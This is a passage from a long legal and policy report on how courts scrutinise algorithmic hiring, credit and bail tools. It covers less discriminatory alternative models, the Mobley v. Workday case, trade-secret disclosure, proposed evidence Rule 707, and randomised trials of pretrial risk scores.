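| Selected applicants who would do badly | 14 | 14 |

Both models select 80 people and are right about 86 per cent of applicants. An employer using Model 1 can't say that accuracy required it to select fewer women. But the applicant still has to find Model 2, and she doesn't have the training data. For this reason, Black, Kim, Barocas and two co-authors argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that companies that develop or use these models should have a duty to make a reasonable search for alternatives before deployment.

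Benjamin Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas examine the limits of such a search in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* One limit is arithmetical. Suppose 60 of the 100 men would do well by the employer's measure, but only 20 of the 100 women. A perfect model would select 60 per cent of the men and 20 per cent of the women, a gap of 40 percentage points. Each mistake can narrow that gap by at most one point. A model that is 86 per cent accurate makes 28 mistakes among the 200 applicants, so it must leave a gap of at least 12 points. Reducing the gap further means accepting more mistakes or questioning the measure, which may reflect supervisors' biased ratings.

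A second limit is that an expert with hindsight can nearly always find a model that would have produced less disparity on a fixed set of past cases, but that model may not do so for new applicants. Black, Talia Gillis and Zara Hall warn of a related danger they call "d-hacking", in which a company keeps searching until some model looks fair in testing, but the result won't last in use.

Laufer and colleagues also prove that finding the least discriminatory model at a given level of performance is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every large case. They add that an alternative that meets a company's needs can still leave consumers worse off, including members of the disadvantaged group. But simple searches that needed little computation often found models with less disparity. A vendor therefore can't justify not looking by saying that a perfect search is impossible. An applicant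 also shouldn't win merely because her expert found a model that fits last year's data better.

### Correcting a model by race or sex

To measure a disparity, a developer has to know which group each person belongs to, and most methods of reducing the disparity also use that information. But American law strongly favors decisions that ignore race and sex, and treating people differently because of either can count as disparate treatment, or intentional discrimination. In *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias*, Xiang warns that courts could end up allowing biased algorithms and forbidding the corrections. Fear of liability already discourages companies from collecting the data they need to check for disparities.

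A 2019 proposal by the US housing department would have shielded housing algorithms from disparate impact claims if they did not use protected characteristics or close substitutes for them. As Xiang points out, removing these inputs does little to prevent bias. The department dropped the language on algorithms from its final rule in 2020.

Since 1991, Title VII has barred employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs according to race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer that corrected a hiring tool by setting separate thresholds for these groups to equalise error rates would plainly risk violating this ban, even if equal error rates were a good measure of fairness.

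New Haven gave firefighters a promotion exam and discarded the results because few minority candidates had scored high enough for promotion. White and Hispanic firefighters who had done well sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). It held that an employer can't discard test results to avoid a disparate impact claim unless it has a strong basis in evidence that it would lose one.

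Kim reads *Ricci* narrowly. The firefighters had studied for the exam and taken it, whereas nobody has a settled claim to the results of a model that is still in development. The decision supports her, because the Court said employers may consider how to design a fair test before they give it. On her reading, a vendor can compare models' results by race during development and choose the model with less disparity.

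Hellman proposes using race only to decide which other facts a tool should count. She thinks this is easier to defend than a separate threshold because it doesn't hold anyone to a different standard. A court might still object that the finished model treats two applicants with identical records differently because of their race.

Xiang looks to causation for a solution. Discrimination statutes forbid decisions made "because of" a protected characteristic, and the Supreme Court has required robust causation in disparate impact cases. Suppose supervisors at a firm gave women lower ratings than men for the same work. A developer who used employees' sex to estimate and remove that penalty would be counteracting an effect of sex rather than adding one. Xiang admits that causation is hard to show, particularly in machine learning, which relies on correlations. The developer would have to prove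 how much of the difference in ratings came from the supervisors' bias.

Kim's reading requires the least from a court, and it fits well with model multiplicity. If neither of two models uses race or sex as an input, a developer who picks the one with less disparity hasn't altered anyone's score. The choice still carries legal risk because race or sex influenced it. Lawyers have also become more cautious about any deliberate use of race since the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious university admissions in 2023.

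### Suing the vendor

If the vendor is the defendant, it can't argue that it was unable to change the product. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued a vendor, Workday, whose software many employers use to process job applications. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, said that employers using Workday had rejected him more than 100 times since 2017, once less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m.

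Workday replied that it only sells software, and that the discrimination statutes cover employers and employment agencies. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She reasoned that the statutes also cover an employer's agents, and that Mobley had plausibly claimed that employers handed Workday part of their traditional job of rejecting or advancing candidates. She saw no reason to treat software differently from a person reading résumés.

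Lin asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The lawyer accepted that employers who knew nothing about it couldn't be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor weren't liable either, she reasoned, nobody would be. An unwitting employer in that example might still face a disparate impact claim, but it could raise the off-the-shelf defence.

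Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims continue. The District Court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed people aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Lin treated Workday's "AI recommendation system" as a single policy affecting them all, even though employers gave its recommendations different weight. In July 2025 she added applicants screened by HiredScore, a business Workday had acquired. According to the case history *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Workday had objected that HiredScore was a separate product with different algorithms, an argument Lin left for later.

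On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the group suing over age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the two filings. Workday says that the case involves three features, built by two companies and trained on different data, and that each customer switches them on and configures them for itself. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge".

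Lin therefore has to decide what counts as a single product, much as in the HireZone example. If there is one system, thousands of applicants can use the same evidence, but if every customer's configuration counts as a separate practice, almost nobody could afford to sue. Lin can't settle this from the code alone. The number of separate models is a technical fact, but Lin also has to decide which differences between them matter to the claim.

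Workday also argues that no evidence shows its AI ever scored most of the people who joined the case. It notes that the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This is a fair point about causation but a weak test of the software. People joined the case because employers had rejected them, so their accounts can't show whether older applicants did worse when a feature was on. Showing that would require comparing older and younger applicants at employers with and without the feature.

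The plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages. A magistrate judge had ruled in May 2026 that Workday didn't control its customers' applicant data, while some of those customers were telling the plaintiffs to get it from Workday. She also ruled that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's own bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data to give legal advice. Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* recommends that other companies run their bias testing through lawyers so that privilege can protect it too. The plaintiffs won access to reports about Workday's own workforce, because Workday uses the tools itself.

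Other rulings have gone against the company. In June 2026, Lin allowed claims under California's employment law because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. She held that the company is directly responsible for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims over age, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that applicants can't bring such claims.

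Judge Lin will hear the November motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates. The largest certified group has only an age claim. The law doesn't require a search for alternatives in age claims, so a judge may never rule on whether Workday should have built a different model for those applicants. The race and disability claims are more likely to raise that question.

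A housing case shows that suing a vendor can change a design without any such ruling. Tenants in Massachusetts sued SafeRent, which scored rental applicants, partly because its score ignored the value of their housing vouchers. In 2024 the company settled for about $2.3 million without admitting fault. It agreed to stop giving landlords scores for voucher holders unless an independent expert had validated them. In 2025 Arshon Harper instead sued a buyer, the broadcaster Sirius XM, for race discrimination over its use of hiring software from the vendor iCIMS. His case directly raises the question of an employer's responsibility for a tool it purchased.

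### Federal enforcement since April 2025

Private lawsuits matter more now because the federal government has stopped bringing cases of this kind. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reported that on 23 April 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. The EEOC had made hiring technology a priority, but Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) says the order makes it difficult for the agency to investigate technology that discriminates unintentionally.

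In June 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional because they press employers to discriminate by race. The Employer Handbook's *The DOJ Called the EEOC's Disparate Impact Guidelines Unconstitutional* lists three limits the opinion would place on disparate impact liability. Employers must face only a low bar for business necessity, and plaintiffs must prove robust causation and identify an equally effective alternative.

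A court that adopted these limits would strengthen the off-the-shelf defence. Model multiplicity would then matter more, since a model with the same accuracy and less disparity is a natural candidate for an equally effective alternative. But the opinion doesn't bind courts. It leaves Title VII unchanged, and people can still bring private and state-law claims, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out.

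The EEOC also plans to rescind its part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which set out how employers can show that a test is job-related. The National Law Review reported a target of November 2026 for final action. Under the 1978 guidelines, employers validating a test should look into alternatives and, if two are about equally valid, prefer the one with less adverse impact. This is an early version of the duty to search that Black and her co-authors want.

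Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. Employers who stop may miss a disparity that an applicant could still sue over, while those who test and then change the tool may face accusations that they acted because of race.

### Indirect discrimination in the European Union

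EU law prohibits indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The employer can justify the rule if it pursues a legitimate aim by means that are appropriate and necessary. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that justification. Whether there were alternatives is therefore part of the employer's case, because a rule is hard to call necessary if a less harmful one would have worked.

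Opacity can also count against an employer. In the *Danfoss* case (1989), women at a Danish company earned less on average under a pay system that employees couldn't understand. The European Court of Justice held that the employer had to prove the system wasn't discriminatory. By the same reasoning, an employer would have trouble defending itself by saying it didn't know how its purchased hiring tool worked.

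*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, identifies a different weakness in European discrimination law. Judges have seldom set numerical thresholds for disadvantage and have often relied on common sense about who a rule would affect. This works for a rule against part-time workers, most of whom are women, but less well for an algorithm that rejects people in a pattern nobody would guess.

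Wachter and colleagues propose that courts start from a standard statistic, conditional demographic disparity. It compares a group's share of the people rejected with its share of the people accepted, among applicants who are similar in some relevant way. Suppose a company fills two jobs, each with 200 applicants. The first job has 40 places, and women make up 75 per cent of both the accepted and the rejected. The second has 160 places, and women make up 25 per cent of both. Across the company, women are 65 per cent of the people rejected and 35 per cent of those accepted, yet there is no disparity within either job. Under the proposal, judges decide which comparison is fair. If recruiters had steered women towards the first job, comparing applicants only within each job would hide the effect of that steering.

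## How can a court find out what was chosen, and understand it?

A judge who wants to know whether an employer should have used a different model needs the model, its test results, or at least a good description of both. She also has to understand this material well enough to see where the developers had a choice. The vendor may refuse to hand it over, and if she does get it, she may not know what to look for.

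### Trade secrets and protective orders

Vendors often say that a tool's design is a trade secret. Rebecca Wexler criticised such claims in criminal cases in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), and Selbst and colleagues cite three rulings in vendors' favour. In 2015, a California appeal court refused a defendant the source code of a DNA program because he hadn't shown that it was "relevant and necessary". An Arizona court refused defendants the code of a breath-test machine because they hadn't shown "substantial need", and a Florida court found that such code wasn't "material" enough. These tests are hard to meet because a defendant usually has to read the code to find out what is wrong with it.

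Wexler argues that a protective order can protect a trade secret without withholding the evidence. The order lets named people examine confidential material for the case, on terms the judge sets. Judges routinely issue these orders in lawsuits between business rivals, who have far more use for a stolen trade secret than a prisoner does. Companies answer that code can still leak, and that outsiders can test a program without reading its code. Testing may be enough if the only dispute is how often the program is wrong, but it may not reveal what the designers decided to leave out.

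The California case concerned a program called TrueAllele. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeal court ordered disclosure of the same program's code under a protective order. The developer had offered much narrower access, on terms that would have kept most experts from doing useful work. A defence expert could have looked at about 170,000 lines of code while taking only handwritten notes, and would have been liable for $1 million if anything leaked.

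A protective order can let a defendant's expert examine a program's code but stop the expert from sharing the findings with other defendants. In a New York case in 2016, the federal judge Valerie Caproni ordered the city's crime laboratory to give a defendant's lawyers the code for its own DNA program. Their expert, Nathaniel Adams, found that the program dropped some data from its calculations. The laboratory hadn't disclosed this, but it defended the program. A protective order barred Adams from telling other defendants what he had found until Caproni lifted it in 2017, at ProPublica's request.

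Code rarely records why programmers made a choice, so a court may need other documents more than the code. *Shaping Our Tools* (2020), a book chapter on automated tools in the professions, points out that transparency means different things in different fields. Computer scientists usually mean openness about a model or its outputs, and pay less attention to the subjective choices behind it. Statisticians and social scientists also expect to learn how researchers gathered and cleaned the data and which thresholds they picked. A judge interested in design choices should ask for these details too.

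Some of that information is public. Anyone can look up the PSA's points and its definition of a missed court date. In other cases a different rule prevents disclosure, as when attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias tests. Sometimes there is no record to disclose because nobody wrote one.

### What a company must explain in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Deeks notes that it doesn't specify what form an explanation must take, so lawyers and computer scientists debated the question at length. The EU Court of Justice settled part of it in *Dun and Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025.

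A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check suggested that she couldn't afford it. CK asked Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had carried out the check, to explain the result. The company gave her some information but withheld the rest, citing trade secrecy.

The court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, so the company couldn't simply send her a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation. It might be enough to tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result.

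The judges also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when disclosure would reveal a trade secret. A company that claims secrecy must now give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's in each case and decides how much the person may see.

This is a better position than Eric Loomis had, because nobody outside the company that made COMPAS could check its claim of secrecy. But the ruling is mainly about how a company used someone's data, and much less about why it designed the system as it did. Suppose CK learned that two more years at the same address would have got her the contract. She could check whether the company had her address history right, but she still wouldn't know how many reliable customers the operator was willing to turn away to avoid one bad debt, or who had decided that.

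A judge who examines the secret file might find out what was chosen, but she may have to read it without CK's lawyer or expert there to point out what matters.

The right also applies only to decisions that are sufficiently automated. The same court held in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A score that an official treats as one factor among several may not be covered.

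### What judges know about error rates

In *Daubert* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to check that scientific evidence is reliable before admitting it. It suggested they ask whether anyone can test the theory and potentially prove it false, how often the method is wrong, whether other scientists have reviewed it, and how widely they accept it. Many states adopted the same approach.

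Sophia Gatowski and her co-authors surveyed 400 state trial judges from across the United States about scientific evidence in *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001). The judges overwhelmingly supported their role as gatekeepers. But only 5 per cent clearly understood falsifiability, the idea that a scientific claim must be open to disproof, and only 4 per cent clearly understood error rates. Of the judges surveyed, 48 per cent said their education hadn't adequately prepared them for the range of scientific evidence they saw.

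These figures are about 25 years old and come from judges who had no expert to explain the terms, so they can't show how a judge would do today after a day of testimony. Still, error rates are central to arguments about algorithms, and judges can misread them without noticing. In the *Bridges* case on facial recognition, the lower court accepted figures that left out everyone the system scanned and correctly did not flag.

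Recent surveys have measured judges' use of AI tools and their experience with deepfakes, but not their understanding of algorithms. Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) describes a December 2025 survey of a random sample of 502 federal judges, of whom 112 replied. The questions covered their use of tools such as large language models, which a judge could use every day without knowing what a false positive rate is. The Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the federal courts, surveyed trial judges about deepfakes, which are recordings or images fabricated with AI. Only 15 of the 931 judges who responded had dealt with a deepfake challenge, according to Furman (2026) in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*.

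Kleanthous and Kasinidou (2025) questioned 150 law students and young lawyers, rather than judges, for *Legal Affiliates’ Views on Algorithmic Decision-Making*. Participants often defined algorithmic fairness as the absence of discrimination and named sensitive attributes as a main source of unfairness. A lawyer with that view would look first for race among a tool's inputs. She could easily miss the problem in the hospital software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. That software didn't use race, but it disadvantaged Black patients because it predicted cost.

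Chief Justice Roberts's remark about "sociological gobbledygook" in *Gill v. Whitford* illustrates how uncomfortable some judges are with statistics, but one judge's remark is little evidence of what judges in general can learn. Lawyers may be part of the problem too. Selbst and colleagues quote the appeal judge Richard Posner, who complained about lawyers' aversion to technical matters in a case where scientific detail should have received more attention.

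### Who can explain a tool to the court

Judges don't have to work out a tool's design alone. They can get help from several sources, and each leaves something out.

| Source of help | What it supplies | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Experts hired by the parties | Detailed analysis of the tool in dispute, which the other side can challenge | Equal resources, since one side may be unable to pay |
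| An expert appointed by the judge | An explanation from someone who works for neither side | Authority to decide which errors matter most |
| Amicus briefs, filed by outsiders to the case | Knowledge that the parties don't have or don't want to share | Cross-examination, and sometimes a disinterested author |
| Judicial training | General concepts, before any case depends on them | Facts about a particular tool |
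| Reference manuals | Explanations a judge can consult when she needs them | Facts about a particular tool, and recent developments |
| Specialist courts | Judges who see similar questions repeatedly | Coverage of the many ordinary cases in which algorithms appear |

Party experts have the best record of exposing design choices, but mostly in products liability cases, where a large award can pay for them.

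Federal judges can appoint their own expert under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, but they seldom do. In a 1993 study by the Federal Judicial Center, only about a fifth of the judges who responded had ever used the power.

A neutral expert can also end up making the value judgement. Suppose a judge appoints a statistician to say whether a bail tool is fair. The statistician calculates every error rate correctly, then calls the tool fair because its flags are equally reliable for Black and white defendants. He has chosen predictive parity over equal false positive rates, and the judge may not realise there was a choice. She would do better to ask him to report all the rates and explain why they conflict, without giving an overall verdict.

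Outsiders can fill gaps that the parties leave, but only if the court lets them. Wisconsin's justices turned down a brief offered by the company behind COMPAS. A specialist court might need less outside help, but it would have to deal with bail hearings, hiring and medical negligence, which have little law in common. The history of the Federal Circuit's test for design patents also suggests that specialists can keep a poor test for decades.

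Training and expert evidence work best together. A judge who has never heard of a target variable is unlikely to ask an expert about it, but after learning the term in a seminar, she still needs someone to tell her what the tool in her case predicts.

### The draft federal rule on AI evidence

Under Rule 702, federal judges already check the reliability of software that an expert witness relies on. The law is less clear when no expert testifies. For example, a police officer might run a photograph through facial recognition software and report the match without knowing how the program works. According to an abstract by the legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), no federal rule squarely stops an officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

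The federal judiciary's evidence committee tried to close this gap with a new Rule 707, which it published for comment in August 2025. The rule would have applied Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert. The committee received 59 written comments by the deadline, according to its chair, Judge Furman. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The Justice Department prefers no rule because it thinks the problem hasn't yet appeared in court. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, said her colleagues already see such evidence. She distinguished between copying the contents of a phone, which may need no expert, and feeding them into an AI tool that infers how people are related.

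The committee revised the draft in May 2026. It now covers evidence produced by artificial intelligence, and it would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system produced the evidence reliably. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation studies. The draft comes with a note advising judges to consider, among other things:

- whether the training data represent the population in the case;
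- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances;
- whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it, and whether they and the other side have access to it;
- whether the other side has received enough information about how and why it works.

According to the note, if nobody can explain how a system reaches its results, a judge should usually find that the party hasn't proved it reliable. The party could overcome this by having an expert describe the training and by showing a low error rate.

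Nearly all of this concerns reliability. The note also warns about bias in data or formulas and about "function creep", the use of a system for purposes its makers didn't intend. A judge could use that warning to ask about the target variable. But the note doesn't mention fairness metrics or who chose a threshold, although facial recognition software also needs one to decide what counts as a match. The phrase "a low rate of error" doesn't specify which kind of error matters or how low the rate must be.

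Rule 707 also wouldn't cover most of the cases discussed so far. Federal evidence rules, apart from those on privilege, don't apply to bail or sentencing hearings, so a rule like this would not have helped someone in Loomis's position. In a hiring case, an applicant's score is usually part of the conduct she is suing over. Neither side offers it as an expert opinion about her abilities, so the rule probably wouldn't apply.

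Proposed Rule 707 isn't in force and may never be. In May 2026 the advisory committee decided to study the revised draft further instead of publishing it, and its parent committee did the same in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) said at the time that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The advisory committee then scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule was needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project.

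### The Reference Manual and UNESCO's guidelines

American judges have used the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* since 1994. The Federal Judicial Center and the National Academies released the fourth edition on 31 December 2025, according to Dechert. It adds a guide to computer science and the *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (Baker and Hobart, 2025).

The Federal Judicial Center says the manual is meant to help judges assess disputed issues on the basis of sound expert evidence. Judges would naturally consult it when deciding whether a validation study is any good, but they are less likely to consult it about whether a bail statute lets a county predict every kind of missed court date, because that is a question about the statute. The center sends printed copies to federal judges, but state judges make most bail and sentencing decisions, and they have to look for the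 manual online or elsewhere.

Baker and Hobart had already written a shorter guide with Matthew Mittelsteadt, the Federal Judicial Center's *An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence for Federal Judges* (2023). It lists four questions for judges, which beSpacific reproduces: how courts are using AI and whether whoever decides the facts understands its strengths and risks; whether an application is reliable and relevant; whether its use is lawful; and whether an algorithm, a human or both made "the judicial decision".

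The last question comes closest to design choices. If a judge follows a tool's recommendation, whoever set the threshold has made part of the decision. But she could answer that she made the decision herself, since she was free to ignore the recommendation, and never ask about the threshold. Similarly, the question about lawfulness covers the choice of target in principle, but only a judge who knows that developers choose targets would think to raise it.

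UNESCO's *Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* (2025) set out 15 non-binding principles for judiciaries around the world. Some, such as accuracy and auditability, are about reliability. Others, such as human rights and proportionality, require a court to make a value judgement about whether a tool's benefits justify its effects on people. Because the guidelines are mainly for courts that use AI themselves, they would be more useful to a judiciary deciding whether to adopt a bail tool than to a judge deciding whether an employer should have bought different software.

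There is demand for guidance. In an earlier UNESCO survey of judges, prosecutors and lawyers in 96 countries, 44 per cent had used AI tools for work, but only 9 per cent said their organisation had issued guidelines or provided training.

### Questions for a tool's sponsor

A judge can start by asking a few questions of whoever wants the court to accept a tool or its results. In an invented example, a county uses software that recommends detention for any defendant whose predicted risk is above 40 per cent. State law allows detention to prevent flight. A defendant challenges the software, and the judge tells the county to answer six questions in writing.

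| Question | The county's answer | Legal issue |
|---|---|---|
| What does the tool predict? | Any missed court date, whatever the reason | Does the statute allow detention for that risk? |
| For whom did researchers validate it? | 1,000 released defendants in another state | Is it reliable enough for defendants here? |
| Who set the threshold, and how did they weigh the two kinds of error? | The vendor set it and kept no record of its reasons | Did someone with legal authority make the choice? |
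| Which fairness metrics does it meet, and which does it fail? | Flags are equally reliable for both groups, but false positive rates differ | Does discrimination law require the county to justify the difference? |
| What alternatives did the developers reject, and why? | Predicting only absences that led to a warrant, because there were fewer of them | Could the county achieve its lawful aim with less harm? |
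| What does the tool leave for the judge to consider? | The reasons for past absences | Does the defendant get a fair chance to explain them? |

The answer about the target might decide the case. If "flight" means deliberately avoiding court, a score that predicts any missed court date doesn't measure what the statute requires, and the judge can conclude that without examining the formula. If the statute covers every absence, she moves on to the other answers.

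She can work out what the threshold implies even though the vendor kept no record. If she counts only the harm from mistakes, a cut-off of 40 per cent implies that one missed court date is 1.5 times as bad as one needless detention, because 1 / (1 + 1.5) = 0.4. The county, which may never have considered this ratio, can then say whether it accepts it.

The answer about fairness could easily have been incomplete. Suppose the tool's rates match those for groups A and B in the earlier example. The county could truthfully tell the court that the tool's flags are equally reliable for both groups and that it misses the same share of absentees in each. The judge would learn that the false positive rates are 40 and 10 per cent only by asking which metrics the tool fails.

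The law determines what she can do about the unequal error rates. A claim under the US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection usually requires proof of intentional discrimination, so the error rates wouldn't be enough on their own. If an employer used a similar tool to reject applicants, the first step of a disparate impact claim would be to compare the share of each group it rejected, rather than error rates. Here the tool flagged 50 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B.

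The importance of each question also depends on the kind of case. In the lawsuit over the tumour software, the main questions would be which images the developers tested and what they left to the doctor, because both bear on who should have dealt with the lighting. In a race discrimination claim over hiring, rejected alternatives could decide the third step, but in a federal age claim the employer wouldn't have to show that it had considered any alternatives.

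No judge could go through all this in a bail hearing that lasts a few minutes. Instead, the county could answer these questions once for each version of the tool and file the answers where every defence lawyer can read them. An expert could check the answers then, under a protective order if necessary, and the county would update them whenever it changed the target, the threshold or the model.

Some answers will be "we don't know". A judge who learns that nobody in government approved the threshold may have no power to set a better one, but she can give the recommendation less weight, or none. A court reviewing the county's policy may be able to send the decision back to the officials who should have made it.

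## Does understanding a tool change what judges decide?

Publishing how a bail tool works helps defendants only if the information changes what judges do with its scores. Nearly all of the many studies on how judges respond to scores compare people who see a score with people who don't. Some experiments also add a warning about the tool's limits. These comparisons don't show whether understanding the choices behind a score changes what judges decide.

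The defendant who missed two hearings while in hospital might get a failure-to-appear score of 5 from the PSA. A judge who sees only the score learns that he counts as high risk. If she also reads a warning that the tool makes mistakes, she may trust all its scores a little less. If she knows that the tool ignores the reasons for absences, she can discount this man's score and still take a 5 seriously when a defendant skipped court on purpose.

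### Trials in Wisconsin and Utah

Dane County, Wisconsin, held the first randomised field trial of a risk score in court. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* explains that from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, staff numbered cases as they arrived and provided a PSA report only for even-numbered cases. Court commissioners, the judicial officers who hold first hearings there, then chose between cash bail and a signature bond. With or without the report, they had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and defence lawyers sometimes told them about the defendant's job and family.

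*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. Giving commissioners the PSA report moved their decisions slightly towards its recommendations but didn't make them more accurate. A decision counted as accurate if it imposed cash bail on someone who would otherwise miss court or offend, or gave a signature bond to someone who wouldn't. Automatically following every recommendation would have led to needless cash bail more often than the commissioners' own decisions did.

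In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) found that final results were similar whether or not commissioners had the report. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, commissioners gave a signature bond to 45 per cent with the report and 58 per cent without it. But across all cases, the rate of new criminal activity was 28 per cent with the report and 27 per cent without it. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't change significantly either.

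Griffin and colleagues suggest two likely reasons, though they aren't certain of either. The PSA was poor at telling higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones in Dane County, and bail rarely changed what people did. They estimate that only about 5 per cent of defendants would misbehave if released on a signature bond but not under a bail condition such as low cash bail. If so, even a commissioner who fully understood a perfect tool could have prevented misconduct by only about 5 defendants in 100. Better decisions could still have spared other defendants a pointless payment, but the PSA doesn't predict whose behaviour bail would change.

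Imai and colleagues report a larger trial in four Utah counties that covered 9,855 first arrests. Judges there were much harsher than the tool, but in Dane County the tool was harsher than the commissioners. The table gives percentages of all cases, calculated from the two sets of published results.

| | Dane County, no report | Dane County, with report | Utah, no report | Utah, with report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
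| Decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |
| Cash bail despite a recommendation to release | 9% | 7% | 53% | 46% |
| Release despite a recommendation of bail | 21% | 17% | 5% | 6% |

The report raised judges' agreement with its recommendations by about 6 percentage points in both Utah and Dane County. In Utah, this cut the use of cash bail from about 82 to 76 per cent of cases. In Dane County, the overall use of cash bail hardly moved because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. Utah judges who had the report still imposed cash bail in 72 per cent of the cases where it recommended release.

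Whether the report improved decisions in Utah depends partly on how one weighs the possible harms. Imai and colleagues repeated their comparison with different weights for new crime, the burden of bail and regret over imposing it needlessly. Decisions made with the report tended to look better when the researchers assigned a heavier burden to cash bail.

### When judges depart from the score

Virginia judges see risk scores at sentencing, when the law gives them more than risk to consider. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentences in response to the scores but also departed from the recommendations in systematic ways. The scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. In an earlier version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac reported that judges seemed to use the scores less over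 time.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), summarising the Virginia research, notes that judges were also lenient with young defendants who had high scores. The judges may have known how much youth raises a score and corrected for it, or they may have thought young people less to blame, without considering how the score worked. Knowledge of the tool less easily explains why Black defendants tended to get longer sentences than the recommendations implied, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think may reflect bias.

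*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) reports Megan Stevenson's finding that Kentucky judges' use of bail scores rose sharply and then, as official support faded, fell just as sharply. Ben-Michael and colleagues list Alex Albright's work on Kentucky bail decisions among studies that rely on a tool's thresholds or gradual introduction, so it too concerns what happens when judges see scores.

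Judges in the same system can treat recommendations very differently. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) found that 15 per cent of judges followed recommendations to release less than 40 per cent of the time, while 22 per cent followed them more than 70 per cent of the time. Judges who often followed them released over three times as many defendants as judges who seldom did, yet the defendants assigned to each group reoffended at the same rate. When judges departed from a recommendation, they often gave criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more weight than the tool did.

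Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang in which a minority of the 62 judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges were less likely to release people with violent charges or aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although having one was a weak predictor of misconduct.

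Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that tools have had modest effects at most and judges don't seem to rely on them too much. They also cite a review of 22 observational studies, whose combined results imply that tools reduced the odds of incarceration by 37 per cent. That would be a large change, lowering a jailing rate of 40 per cent to about 30 per cent. But more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, so the randomised trials deserve more weight.

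### Scores and poverty

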